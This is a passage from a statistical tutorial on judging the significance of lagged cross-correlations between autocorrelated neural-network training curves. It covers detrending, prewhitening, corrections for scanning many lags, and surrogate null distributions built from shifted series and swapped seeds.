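### Limits of the approximation

All of these figures are large-sample approximations, but the effective sample size here is only five. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.44 puts about 2% of its values beyond ±1, which is impossible for a correlation. Bartlett's sum also counts more pairs of points at long lags than a short series contains. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, use a version that multiplies the term for lag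 $u$ by $(n-u)/n$, which lowers the standard error in the example from 0.44 to 0.42. They then apply a $t$-test based on the effective sample size, which puts the 5% limit at about 0.77 instead of 0.86, though with either limit only a very strong correlation counts as evidence.

The approximation fails when autocorrelation is stronger. Granger and Newbold point out that a correlation with a variance above 1/3 cannot have a distribution with a single peak at zero. With 50 points and equal coefficients, the variance passes 1/3 once the coefficients exceed 0.94. At 0.95, the formula gives a 5% limit of 1.22, although no correlation can exceed 1. Ernst and Huang derive formulas for approximating the exact distribution for a given $n$, at least for two autoregressions with the same coefficient and normally distributed shocks.

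The researcher must also estimate the autocorrelations from the same 50 points. A small error matters, because raising both coefficients from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the effective sample size. Summing the sample autocorrelations over all lags avoids choosing a model but also adds up their noise. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024) simulated smooth series of 500 to 2,000 points in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* and found that this noise biases the estimated effective sample size when a series is short relative to how slowly it varies. A training log with 50 checkpoints is shorter than any series they tested.

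### What Dean and Dunsmuir simulated

Dean and Dunsmuir (2016), in *Dangers and uses of cross-correlation in analyzing time series*, wrote for psychologists and neuroscientists who use cross-correlations to decide which of two signals leads. They generated two independent autoregressions of 200 points with coefficients of 0.9. The correlation was small and not significant at lag 0, but it rose to 0.37 when they shifted one series by 20 points. That is well beyond the usual limit of 0.14, so a reader of the plot could easily have reported a lead of 20 time points between two unconnected series. Bartlett's formula gives a limit of 0.43 for these series, and 0.37 falls within it.

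They then simulated many pairs of 100-point series. They called a cross-correlation function spurious if it passed the usual limit at three or more lags, since chance alone should produce about 1.65. With both coefficients at 0.8 or above, around 90% of the functions were spurious. The rate was still around 20% when the coefficients were only 0.05, but autocorrelation that weak can hardly explain it. An expected count of 1.65 at the 5% level implies 33 lags, and 33 independent tests would produce three or more false positives 23% of the time. These false positives come from scanning many lags and need a separate correction.

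Dean and Dunsmuir also tested whether averaging helps, using 30 simulated pairs of unrelated series. When they averaged the series into one $x$ and one $y$, the correct limit for the correlation between the two was still about ±0.6. The average of several autoregressions with the same coefficient is another autoregression with that coefficient, so it is as autocorrelated as a single series. Similarly, averaging the training curves of three seeds before correlating them reduces the noise in each curve, but it doesn't add independent time points or remove any trend the seeds share. When Dean and Dunsmuir instead averaged the 30 cross-correlation functions, the false peaks disappeared, but the correlations at neighbouring lags still rose and fell together, which can look like a real pattern.

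### Differencing

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous checkpoint, $x_t - x_{t-1}$. A straight-line trend becomes a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation, and a random walk becomes a series of independent steps. When Granger and Newbold differenced their random walks, false positives fell from 76% to 8%. With only 100 simulated pairs, 8% is compatible with the intended 5%.

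The cost is extra noise. If each measurement has an independent error $e_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_t - e_{t-1}) = 2\sigma^2$$

Differencing removes most of a slowly varying signal, because the signal changes little between checkpoints. Suppose the metric and the outcome share a signal with variance 1 and autoregressive coefficient 0.9, and each has independent measurement noise with variance 0.25. Their correlation is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. Differencing reduces the signal's variance to $2(1-0.9) = 0.2$ and raises the noise's to 0.5, so the correlation drops to $0.2/0.7 = 0.29$. That is about the usual significance threshold for 50 checkpoints, so a test would miss this strong relationship about half the time.

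Differenced noise is also negatively autocorrelated, because an error that raises one change lowers the next. If both series have this property, the product of their autocorrelations is positive, which again increases the variance of the correlation. Granger and Newbold tested this with random walks that had independent noise added. After differencing, regressions on one to five unrelated series gave false positives about twice as often as they should have, on average. Granger and Newbold recommended differencing strongly autocorrelated series, but did not think it would always solve the problem, and suggested analysing both the original values and the changes.

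Differencing cannot remove a curved trend. It turns an S-shaped curve into a hump centred on the curve's steepest point, and two unrelated humps line up at whatever lag separates them. In the extreme case, the metric and the outcome each jump once, with the outcome jumping ten checkpoints later. Across 50 checkpoints, each differenced series has 48 zeros and a single 1. Their correlation at a lag of ten is above 0.99, and it would be about as high for any other gap. The test treats this as 49 pairs of values, although each series contains only one event. No analysis of a single run can solve this problem, because one run provides only one observation of which event came first.

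The checkpoints must also be evenly spaced, as Pythia's early ones are not, or the changes are not comparable.

### Detrending and using the step as a covariate

Polynomial detrending fits a line or low-degree curve to each series as a function of the training step and keeps the residuals, which are the gaps between the series and the fitted curve. It doesn't double the measurement noise, and it works well if the trend has the fitted shape, but the trends in training curves often don't.

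Let $s$ run from 0 to 1 over training. Suppose a metric rises smoothly as $3s^2 - 2s^3$ and accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at $s = 0.5$. With closely spaced checkpoints, their correlation is 0.90. Subtracting the best straight line from each leaves residuals that correlate at 0.66. Subtracting the best quadratic gives exactly the same result, because both curves are symmetric about their midpoint and the fitted squared term is therefore zero. The curves have in common only that they are S-shaped and change around the same time, but a researcher who tried both fits might mistake the matching results for a sign of robustness.

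A cubic would fit the smooth curve perfectly and leave nothing to correlate. More generally, a trend flexible enough to follow the transition also removes the change the researcher wants to study. With 50 checkpoints and one transition, the researcher can't tell from the data which part of the rise is trend and which is signal.

Another approach is to calculate the partial correlation of $x$ and $y$ given the step. A partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals of the two series after regressing each on the control variable. It therefore equals the detrended correlation when both use the same polynomial terms in the step, and it fails in the same cases. The residuals are usually still autocorrelated, so their correlation needs Bartlett's limit instead of the usual one.

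### Prewhitening

Prewhitening deals with the autocorrelation that remains after the trend is removed. It works because Bartlett's variance falls to $1/n$ if at least one of the two series has no autocorrelation.

1. Remove the trend from both series, for example by differencing.
2. Fit an autoregressive model to $x$. In the first-order case this means estimating $\hat{a}$.
3. Filter $x$ with the fitted model to get $u_t = x_t - \hat{a}\,x_{t-1}$, and check that $u$ has little autocorrelation left.
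4. Apply the *same* filter to $y$, with the same coefficient, to get $v_t = y_t - \hat{a}\,y_{t-1}$.
5. Calculate the cross-correlation of $u$ and $v$ and compare it with $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$.

Using the same filter for both series preserves the timing. If $y_t = d\,x_{t-k} + w_t$, where $w_t$ is unrelated noise, then the filtered series satisfy $v_t = d\,u_{t-k}$ plus filtered noise, and any real peak stays at lag $k$. $v$ may still be autocorrelated, but this doesn't matter as long as $u$ is not. Dean and Dunsmuir prewhitened three of their unrelated pairs and found that at most four of 99 correlations fell just beyond the usual limit, when chance alone would produce about five.

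With 50 points, the fitted coefficient has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-a^2)/n}$, or 0.06 when $a = 0.9$, so an estimate of 0.8 would not be surprising. If both series have a true coefficient of 0.9 and the researcher filters them with 0.8, the filtered series keep an autocorrelation of 0.14 at lag 1, which shrinks by a tenth with each further lag. Bartlett's formula then gives a false-positive rate of about 7%, slightly above the intended 5% but far below the 53% for unfiltered series.

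Errors can be much larger when a simple autoregression doesn't describe the series. Cliff and colleagues passed independent series through digital filters commonly used to clean up signals, then applied standard tests of dependence. At a nominal 5% level, the false-positive rate reached 100% in some cases, with or without prewhitening. Heavily smoothed training curves carry a similar risk. Cliff and colleagues propose calculating the effective sample size from the remaining autocorrelation and using that size in the test. For a prewhitened training curve, this means applying Bartlett's formula to $u$ and $v$ instead of assuming that prewhitening removed all the autocorrelation.

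Prewhitening is also unsuitable for a series with one abrupt transition. The fitted model treats the jump as a single very large shock, so $u$ and $v$ each have one spike, and the largest correlation again comes from one pair of events. Prewhitening suits metrics that fluctuate throughout a run, such as a gradient norm during a long stable stretch of training.

### Two approaches from 2026

In *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, Wu and Summa (2026) correlated validation accuracy over the course of training with the size of the gradient in an image classifier's last layer (roughly, how strongly the training examples push that layer to change). Across 25 classifiers the average correlation was −0.845, with little variation between models. But accuracy normally rises during training, and if the gradient shrinks as the classifier settles, these trends alone could produce a strong negative correlation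 in every model. Wu and Summa calculated confidence intervals by resampling the models, which shows how well the models agree but not whether the correlation is stronger than trends alone would produce. They also report that the correlation held up under smoothing, but smoothing does not remove trends.

For an image-generating model trained for 20,000 steps, Wu and Summa measured the gradient every 2,000 steps, smoothed it with β = 0.9 and aligned it at the best lag within ±10 steps. They used only the last 20% of training, which contains at most three measurements. If the lag is counted in training steps, 10 is a tiny fraction of the spacing between measurements, and if it is counted in measurements, 10 covers the whole run. They describe their experiments as illustrative and leave statistical controls to a later paper. Their better evidence is that choosing the classifier checkpoint with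 the smallest gradient usually gave an accuracy within 0.03 of the best checkpoint's. This practical result doesn't depend on whether the correlation is significant.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, were more careful. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination, and measured how differently individual training examples spread their gradients across the network's parameters. They compared this dispersion with the gap between training and validation accuracy at the same checkpoint, without any lag. They calculated one correlation per run and counted the 90 runs as replicates, not the checkpoints. They also tried several ways of handling trend:

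| Treatment | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 90 |
| Both series smoothed | 0.90 | 90 |
| Linear trend removed | 0.77 | 89 |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.47 | 82 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.44 | 79 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.59 | 85 |

Smoothing raised the correlation. Removing a curved trend cut it roughly in half, so a large part of the original 0.84 reflects two curves that bend in similar ways over training. In Qwen3-1.7B, one of the three models, removing a logarithmic trend lowered the correlation from 0.77 to 0.31, and 7 of the 30 runs no longer had a positive correlation.

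Li and colleagues conclude that the association persists beyond time trends. The residuals correlate positively in 79 of 90 runs, far more than the half expected if they were unrelated. However, runs of the same model on the same task tend to have similarly shaped curves, and if the fitted trend misses part of that shape, the residuals can correlate with the same sign in run after run. Counting runs as replicates doesn't rule this out. Pairing the dispersion from one run with the accuracy gap from another would help, because a correlation due only to the shared curve shape should remain.

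## Scanning many lags and correcting for the scan

The limits in the previous section apply to one lag chosen in advance. Researchers looking for a lead usually calculate the correlation at many lags and report the largest. A scan from −20 to +20 involves 41 tests. If the metric and the outcome are unrelated, and the tests are independent and use the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

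$$1 - 0.95^{41} \approx 0.88$$

Twenty of those lags are positive, so the chance of a false *lead* is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each lag needs a p-value of at most 0.05/41, or about 0.0012. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. The Šidák correction solves $1-(1-p)^{41} = 0.05$ and is exact for independent tests, but its threshold here is almost the same, at 0.00125. The table gives the Bonferroni limits for 50 checkpoints without autocorrelation.

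| Lags scanned | Chance of a false positive, uncorrected | Bonferroni level per lag | Limit for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | ±0.28 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.0071 | ±0.38 |
| 21 | 66% | 0.0024 | ±0.43 |
| 41 | 88% | 0.0012 | ±0.46 |

In the earlier eight-checkpoint example, correcting for all seven lags raises the limit from 0.69 to 0.95, so the peak of 0.73 no longer exceeds it.

Scanning can also hide a real link. Suppose two series without autocorrelation have a true correlation of 0.25 at lag 2 and none at any other lag. With 50 checkpoints, the largest of the 40 chance correlations is above 0.30 about half the time, so the largest correlation in the scan will usually be at a wrong lag. That lag could be almost anywhere in the range, and its correlation could have the wrong sign.

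### Why neighbouring lags rise and fall together

The Bonferroni correction works only if the p-value at each lag is correct. For two unrelated autoregressions with coefficients of 0.9, the standard error of a correlation over 50 checkpoints is about 0.44, so the limit of ±0.46 in the table is only about one standard error from zero. Such a pair exceeds the limit at any given lag about 29% of the time, instead of the intended 0.12%.

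With the right standard error, however, the Bonferroni limit becomes 3.23 × 0.44, or about 1.4, which no correlation can reach. Even the $t$-test on the effective sample size gives a limit of about 0.98.

Bonferroni is too strict here because the 41 correlations are far from independent. Shifting a slowly varying series by one checkpoint hardly changes it, so the correlation hardly changes either. For two independent first-order autoregressions with the same coefficient $a$, Bartlett's theory gives the correlation between $r_k$ and $r_{k+h}$ as approximately

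$$a^{h}\left(1 + h\,\frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2}\right)$$

With $a = 0.9$, this correlation is 0.99 for lags one checkpoint apart, 0.90 for lags five apart and 0.71 for lags ten apart, so a chance peak is broad and spans many neighboring lags.

The number of separate chances for a false positive is correspondingly smaller. A formula by the engineer Stephen Rice gives the rate at which a smooth random curve crosses a given level. Applied to the cross-correlation function, with each $r_k$ divided by its correct standard error, it gives

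$$P(\text{any lag beyond } \pm u) \;\le\; 2\,[1-\Phi(u)] + \frac{Ls}{\pi}\,e^{-u^2/2}$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, $L$ is the width of the scan (40 lags) and $s$ is the typical slope of the curve per lag (0.105 when $a = 0.9$). At $u = 1.96$, the usual 5% limit, the chance of a false positive is at most 25%, not 88%. At the Bonferroni limit of 3.23 it is at most 0.8%, when 5% would be acceptable. A limit of 2.64 is enough to keep it at 5%, and this is the Bonferroni limit for six tests. The 41 lags thus behave roughly like six independent ones.

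These figures assume long series and one simple model of the autocorrelation. For a short training log, repeating the scan on null data is a safer way to find the limit.

### The maximum statistic

The maximum statistic is the largest absolute correlation over all the lags scanned. The researcher tests it as a single quantity, as follows:

1. Fix the range of lags and the treatment of trend before looking at the correlations.
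2. Calculate the correlation at every lag in the range and record the largest absolute value, $M$.
3. Make a null pair, in which each series keeps its own autocorrelation but has no link to the other. The next section explains how.
4. Repeat the whole scan on the null pair and record its largest absolute correlation, at whatever lag it falls.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $B$ null pairs. The p-value is

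$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null maxima at least as large as } M}{B+1}$$

If 31 of 999 null pairs have a maximum at least as large as the real pair's, the p-value is 32/1,000, or 0.032. With only 19 null pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

The null scans have broad humps like those in the real scan, so the method accounts for the dependence between lags without needing a formula for it. The 95th percentile of the null maxima gives a single threshold for every lag in the plot.

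A common mistake is to find the best lag in the real data and then calculate the null correlations at that lag only. This compares the best of 41 real correlations with single null ones. If the lags are independent, the test rejects whenever any lag passes the single-lag limit, so its false-positive rate is still 88%. *Infra‐slow brain–heart–gut electrophysiological interactions reveal a co‐ordinated multisystem physiological network in humans* includes a test of this kind. For each pair of signals, the study kept the lag with the strongest coupling and compared that coupling with 100 surrogates at the same lag. A surrogate is an artificial copy of one series that breaks its link to the other. The study also included a second surrogate test.

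*Subtle methodological variations substantially impact correlation test results in ecological time series* compares the two approaches using simulated populations of a predator and its prey. Reusing the real data's best lag for every surrogate usually produced false-positive rates of 10% or more. Choosing the best lag separately for each surrogate brought the rates back to about what they were without a lag search, and usually detected more of the real links than a test at lag 0. A reviewer pointed out that the simulations covered only simple two-species systems, but the flaw in reusing the lag doesn't depend on the system.

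Software can correct for autocorrelation without correcting for the scan. The R function `ccf_boot`, described in funtimes' *Cross-Correlation of Autocorrelated Time Series*, makes many copies of the two series with the same autoregressive dependence but no correlation between them. It returns a separate band for each lag, at the 95% level by default. With 41 lags, an average of about two correlations will fall outside their bands by chance. The same copies could be used for a maximum statistic if the function also saved the largest correlation from each.

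The maximum tends to come from the lags with the noisiest correlations, so it helps to divide each correlation by its standard deviation over the null pairs before taking the maximum. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series*, show that a similar rescaling can fix a test that shuffles the time points. Shuffling destroys autocorrelation, so the ordinary test can be wrong however long the series is. Dividing the statistic by a standard error that allows for dependence over time makes the test valid for long stationary series, but a log with an effective sample size of five is too short for this result to apply.

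If theory or an earlier run predicts a particular lag, the researcher can test that lag alone, without correcting for a scan. However, a poor prediction can make the test miss a real link. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* reports that its test generally detects links more often at the best lag. In one of its examples, the best lag was 2, and the correlation at lag 0 was no larger than the background.

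### False discovery rates and joint tests

False discovery rate control limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and declares the first $i$ results significant. If the metrics have no real link at any lag, this also keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%, at least for independent tests. But if a real link produces 19 significant lags, the procedure allows about one false lag among 20, and that could be the only lag with a positive sign. The method is better suited to screening hundreds of layers or metrics for a follow-up experiment, where a few false positives do little harm.

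A joint test checks for a link at any lag in the range. The simplest statistic is the sum of the squared correlations. With $n$ checkpoints and no autocorrelation, $n\sum r_k^2$ over 41 lags approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 41 degrees of freedom, and its 5% limit is 56.9. Suppose $n = 50$ and one lag has a correlation of 0.5 while the rest contain only noise. The statistic is then about 12.5 + 40 = 52.5, which is below the joint limit even though the peak passes the Bonferroni limit of 0.46. If ten lags each have a correlation of 0.3, the statistic is about 45 + 31 = 76, which exceeds the joint limit although no single correlation comes near 0.46. The sum is therefore better than the maximum at detecting a weak effect spread over many lags, but worse at detecting one sharp delay.

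Mehta, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Independence Testing for Multivariate Time Series*, developed joint tests that also detect curved relationships. Each test uses a single null hypothesis covering lags 0 to a chosen maximum, obtains one p-value by rearranging blocks of the series, and estimates the lag with the strongest dependence. A small p-value doesn't establish that one metric changes before the other, because the null hypothesis includes lag 0 and the result could come entirely from changes at the same checkpoint.

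### Counting the other choices

Researchers can vary more than the lag. Suppose a study looks at 3 internal metrics in each of 12 layers, with 2 window lengths, 3 ways of removing the trend, and either the whole of training or only its second half. That makes 3 × 12 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 432 scans. With 41 lags each, the study has 17,712 correlations to choose from, about 886 of which would pass a correct 5% test by chance. Correcting only for the 41 lags in the published plot does not account for the other 431 scans.

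The maximum statistic can cover all of them if the program repeats every choice for each null dataset. Each time, the program replaces the outcome, runs all 432 scans and keeps the best result. It should use the same replacement outcome for every metric and layer, so that the internal metrics keep their real relationships to one another. Neighbouring layers often give nearly the same curve, so scanning 12 of them may add little to the correction.

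When scans differ in noise, comparing their largest raw correlations is an unfair way to pick the best result. An undifferenced series with strong autocorrelation produces larger chance correlations than a differenced one, so it would have the largest correlation in most null datasets and make good results from other scans harder to detect. One solution is to convert the maximum from each scan into a p-value using that scan's own null maxima. The researcher then uses the smallest of the 432 p-values as the test statistic and compares it with the smallest p-value in each null dataset.

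The correction also has to account for choices made by eye. If someone looks at a plot and decides to leave out the first tenth of training, the analysis of the null datasets has to allow the same kind of decision, which a program can't easily imitate. It is simpler to explore freely on some seeds and then test one fixed version of the analysis on the others. Another option is to report every version, as Li and colleagues did with their treatments of trend.

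### Long lags and the range of the scan

At a lag of 20 checkpoints, a run with 50 checkpoints gives only 30 pairs of values. The metric's first 30 values are paired with the outcome's last 30, so a change in the metric at checkpoint 35 has no effect on the result.

When pairs are missing, the formula used so far keeps the means and standard deviations of the full series, while other programs recalculate them from the overlapping pairs. *Computational Issues*, a guide for astronomers, recommends recalculating because a series that ends during a rise or fall has a different mean once its ends drop out. The correlations are then noisier at long lags. Without autocorrelation, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18, at lag 20, compared with 0.14 at lag 0. In the guide's example, a peak of 0.45 from 30 overlapping pairs is significant at about the 98% level, but a calculation with all 50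 points would put it at about 99.9%.

Using the same number of pairs at every lag may not solve the problem. Martin and Davidsen (2014), in *Estimating time delays for constructing dynamical networks*, examined a method that holds a window of one series fixed and slides the other past it. In daily temperature records scanned from −200 to +200 days, the best lag fell unusually often at −200 or +200. When they changed the range, the excess moved to the ends of the new range.

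They traced this to a likeness between the cross-correlation and a random walk. If the fixed series is nearly constant compared with its mean, the calculation amounts to a moving sum of the other series. Each extra lag adds one new value to the sum and drops an old one, so the sum wanders like a random walk. The probability that a walk of $L$ steps is highest after step $m$ is

$$P(m) = \binom{2m}{m}\binom{2(L-m)}{L-m}\,2^{-2L}$$

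With 41 lags ($L = 40$) and no link between the metrics, every lag should have the same 2.4% chance of holding the maximum. Instead, the lag at each end of the range has an 8.9% chance and the middle lag has a 1.6% chance.

Subtracting the mean removes most of this bias when the values are independent, but some remains when the autocorrelation fades slowly. Lengthening the window doesn't help. Martin and Davidsen avoided the bias by calculating the correlations from the frequencies in the two series. Most of the long delays in their climate data then moved close to zero.

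For a training log, a reasonable cap on the lag is a fifth of the number of checkpoints. At least 80% of the pairs then remain, and losing the rest raises the standard error by at most 12%. With 50 checkpoints, this means scanning lags from −10 to +10. The cap should be lower if no plausible mechanism would take that long. A maximum at the end of the range can't be treated as a peak, because the correlation might have kept rising beyond it. If the researcher widens the range in response, the null scans have to cover the wider range too.

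### Why the peak can miss the true delay

A significant maximum is evidence of a link at some lag, but it says little about the length of the delay. Suppose the metric is an autoregression and the outcome responds to it after exactly one checkpoint:

$$x_t = 0.9\,x_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + x_{t-1}$$

Substituting the second equation into itself repeatedly gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} 0.9^{\,j}\,x_{t-1-j}$$

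The covariance of $x_{t-k}$ with $x_{t-1-j}$ is proportional to $0.9^{|k-1-j|}$. For $k \ge 1$, the cross-covariance is therefore proportional to

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} 0.9^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,k-1-j} + \sum_{j=k}^{\infty} 0.9^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,j+1-k} \;=\; k\,0.9^{\,k-1} + \frac{0.9^{\,k+1}}{0.19}$$

The table gives this quantity and the resulting correlation. At lag 0 the first term vanishes.

| Lag $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
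|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-covariance | 4.74 | 5.26 | 5.64 | 5.88 | 6.02 | 6.08 | 6.06 | 5.99 | 5.87 |
| Correlation | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The peak is at lag 5, although the true delay is 1. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, a researcher would report a lead of 500 steps for an effect that takes 100. The correlation also varies by only 0.03 from lag 3 to lag 8, so in a real log sampling error largely determines where the maximum falls.

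The peak comes late because each value of $x$ keeps affecting $y$ for many checkpoints and a high value of $x$ usually precedes more high values, so the effects build up before they fade. If $y$ responded to $x$ at the *same* checkpoint, every column in the table would move one lag to the left and the peak would be at lag 4. It would then look as if $x$ led by four checkpoints, even though $y$ started responding immediately.

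Runge, Petoukhov and Kurths (2014), in *Quantifying the Strength and Delay of Climatic Interactions*, analysed this model for any pair of positive coefficients, $a$ for $x$ and $b$ for $y$. When the two series share no shocks at the same time point, the peak moves beyond the true delay of 1 if $b > 1/2$ and $a > (1-b)/b$, regardless of the strength of the link. With $b = 0.9$, any $a$ above 0.11 is enough. If the series do share shocks, the correlations can even be larger on the side that suggests $y$ drives $x$.

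Runge and colleagues found the same pattern in 780 months of temperature records. The correlation between the eastern tropical Pacific and the tropical Atlantic peaked at 0.43, with the Pacific four months ahead. The two series had autoregressive coefficients of 0.95 and 0.91. The researchers then calculated a partial correlation that removes the direct influences on each series, including those from its own past. The only significant link left from the Pacific to the Atlantic was at a lag of one month, with a value of 0.09. Runge, Nowack and colleagues later developed a related method for many variables and nonlinear relationships in *Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2019).

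Prewhitening gives the right peak in the example above. Filtering both series with the coefficient 0.9 turns $x_t$ into $e_t$ and $y_t$ into $x_{t-1}$. The correlation between the filtered series is zero for every $k \le 0$ and $0.44 \times 0.9^{\,k-1}$ for $k \ge 1$. It is 0.44 at lag 1, 0.39 at lag 2 and 0.35 at lag 3. With 50 checkpoints, chance could move the peak to lag 2 or 3, but the jump between lags 0 and 1 is about three standard errors. A log of this length can therefore be enough to establish that the outcome follows the metric, but not by how many checkpoints.

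### An interval for the lag and a test of its sign

Astronomers face the same problem when they measure how long gas around a black hole takes to respond to changes in the light from its centre. Yu's *On Reverberation Mapping Lag Uncertainties* summarises a common method, which is to add random noise to the measurements, draw a random subset of them and find the lag again. The spread of the lags over many repetitions gives the interval.

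Measured accuracy is noisy partly because the test set is finite. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Repeating the scan with random errors of that size added to the accuracy values shows whether measurement noise could have moved the peak. *Computational Issues* reports that peaks are routinely accurate to about half the sampling interval when both curves are smooth, but this result applies to series that rise and fall repeatedly, not to a single jump.

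Short records and slow trends may cause more of the uncertainty in a measured lag than noise does. *On the Reliability of Cross‐Correlation Function Lag Determinations in Active Galactic Nuclei* attributes the bias and large variance of measured lags to these two causes, not to noise or irregular sampling. It warns that the lag measured for one galaxy can change from year to year without any change in the galaxy. Similarly, peak lags of 3 in one seed and 8 in another may come from the same underlying delay. Removing slow trends before the scan improved the study's estimates considerably.

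An interval for the true delay should therefore include the effects of autocorrelation and the length of the run. One way to get it is by simulation:

1. For each candidate delay $d$, fit a simple model in which each series depends on its own past and the outcome responds to the metric after $d$ checkpoints. For negative $d$, let the metric respond to the outcome instead.
2. Simulate many pairs of series from the fitted model, with the same number of checkpoints as the real run.
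3. Treat and scan each simulated pair exactly like the real data, and record its peak lag.
4. Keep $d$ if the observed peak lag falls within the middle 95% of the simulated ones.

The remaining delays form an approximate 95% interval if the model describes the series reasonably well. A claim that the metric leads requires rejecting every delay of zero or less. At the 5% level, this means that for each such $d$, fewer than 5% of the simulated peaks are at or beyond the observed one. In the worked example, a delay of 0 puts the peak at or near lag 4 on average, so an observed peak at lag 5 could not rule out a delay of 0. Using the prewhitened series would give a much better chance of ruling it out.

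With several runs, the researcher can test the sign of the lag without simulating anything. After prewhitening, calculate for each run

$$D = \max_{1 \le k \le K} |r_k| \;-\; \max_{-K \le k \le 0} |r_k|$$

If the series are unrelated, $D$ is positive slightly less than half the time, because the second maximum covers one more lag. If their only link is at lag 0 or below, $D$ is positive even less often. The chance that $D$ is positive in all five independent runs is therefore at most $1/2^5$, or 3.1%. With four runs the bound is 6.3%, so they can't reach the 5% level even if $D$ is positive in all of them.

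## Building a null distribution from shifted series and swapped seeds

Most methods of making null pairs for the maximum statistic leave one series unchanged and replace the other with surrogates. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of surrogate on brain recordings of people listening to a story, and each gave a different significance threshold.

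| Method | Keeps | Breaks | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | The values | Their order, so also trend and autocorrelation | Values at different times are interchangeable |
| Circular shift | The values and nearly all of their order | Alignment over the whole run | A stationary series whose ends join smoothly |
| Phase randomisation | Mean, variance and autocorrelation | Alignment and abrupt changes | A stationary series with normally distributed values |
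| Autoregressive bootstrap | The autocorrelation that the fitted model captures | Alignment and anything the model leaves out | A stationary series and a correct model |
| Linear shift | The values and their order | Alignment over the whole run | The shifted series is stationary |
| Shuffling within blocks | Slow changes from block to block | Order within each block | No trend or autocorrelation within a block |
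| Seed swapping | Every real curve in full | The pairing of metric and outcome from the same run | Interchangeable runs |

### Surrogates made from a single run

Shuffling puts the values of one series in random order. The correlations between the other series and the shuffled copies have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, however autocorrelated the originals were. For 50 checkpoints that is 0.14, so shuffling only reproduces the usual limit of ±0.28 and its false positives. In the data of Geirnaert and colleagues, shuffling gave by far the narrowest null distribution.

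A circular shift moves the series along by some number of checkpoints and puts the values that fall off the end back at the start. This keeps the autocorrelation, except at the artificial join between the original last and first values. In a loss curve that falls from 3 to 1, the join is a jump from 1 back to 3.

A short series has few circular shifts. A window of 20 checkpoints has only 19 besides zero. A program that draws 1,000 random shifts uses each of them about 53 times, and if none gives a correlation as strong as the real one, it reports a p-value of 1/1,001, when the true minimum is 1/20. The 19 shifts also aren't independent if the series varies slowly. Geirnaert and colleagues calculate that 100 independent shifts of a speech signal whose autocorrelation lasts 2.5 seconds require at least 4.25 minutes of data, or 2,040 measurements at their sampling rate. If a training metric's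 autocorrelation lasts 10 checkpoints, a run of 50 checkpoints allows about four independent shifts.

A lag scan leaves even fewer usable shifts. Shifting the outcome by 3 checkpoints moves the whole cross-correlation function by 3 lags, so the real peak can reappear in the surrogate's scan. Suppose a researcher scans lags −10 to +10 over 50 checkpoints, with correlations that also wrap around the ends. The real peak stays in range for 21 of the 50 possible shifts, including zero, so the p-value can't be lower than 21/50, or 0.42. Only shifts of 21 to 29 avoid all the alignments in the real scan. Using these alone leaves nine surrogates and a minimum p-value of 0.10.

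Phase randomisation provides as many different surrogates as needed. It writes the series as a sum of sine waves, keeps the size $A_j$ of each wave and draws its starting point $\phi_j$ at random:

$$y^*_t = \bar{y} + \sum_j A_j \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi j t}{n} + \phi_j\right)$$

According to *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, the phase-randomisation test is valid for stationary series with normally distributed values. A refinement that also keeps the original values covers reversible distortions of such series. An accuracy curve with one jump fits neither description. Its phase-randomised copies wander up and down, and may go below 0 or above 1.

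The autoregressive bootstrap fits an autoregression to the series and simulates new series from it, drawing the shocks from the fitted residuals. The result depends on the fitted coefficient, which tends to be too low when the series is short. If both true coefficients are 0.9 but both estimates are 0.8, Bartlett's formula gives the correlation between simulated pairs a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.44. The 5% limits are then ±0.59, and about 17% of unrelated pairs fall outside them.

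### Harris's linear shift test

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids the artificial join by discarding the ends of one series. Of $T$ checkpoints, the researcher keeps the middle $T-2N$ values of $x$ and correlates them with equally long stretches of $y$, shifted by anything from $-N$ to $N$ checkpoints. Let $m$ be the number of shifts, including zero, whose correlation is at least as large as the unshifted one. If the series are independent and $y$ is stationary, then

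$$P(m \le M) \le \frac{M}{N+1}$$

To prove the case $M=1$, call a shift a winner if its correlation is larger than that of every other shift within $N$ steps. Two winners can't be within $N$ steps of each other, because each correlation would have to be larger than the other. Any $N+1$ consecutive shifts therefore contain at most one winner. Because $y$ is stationary, every shift has the same chance of being a winner, so that chance is at most $1/(N+1)$.

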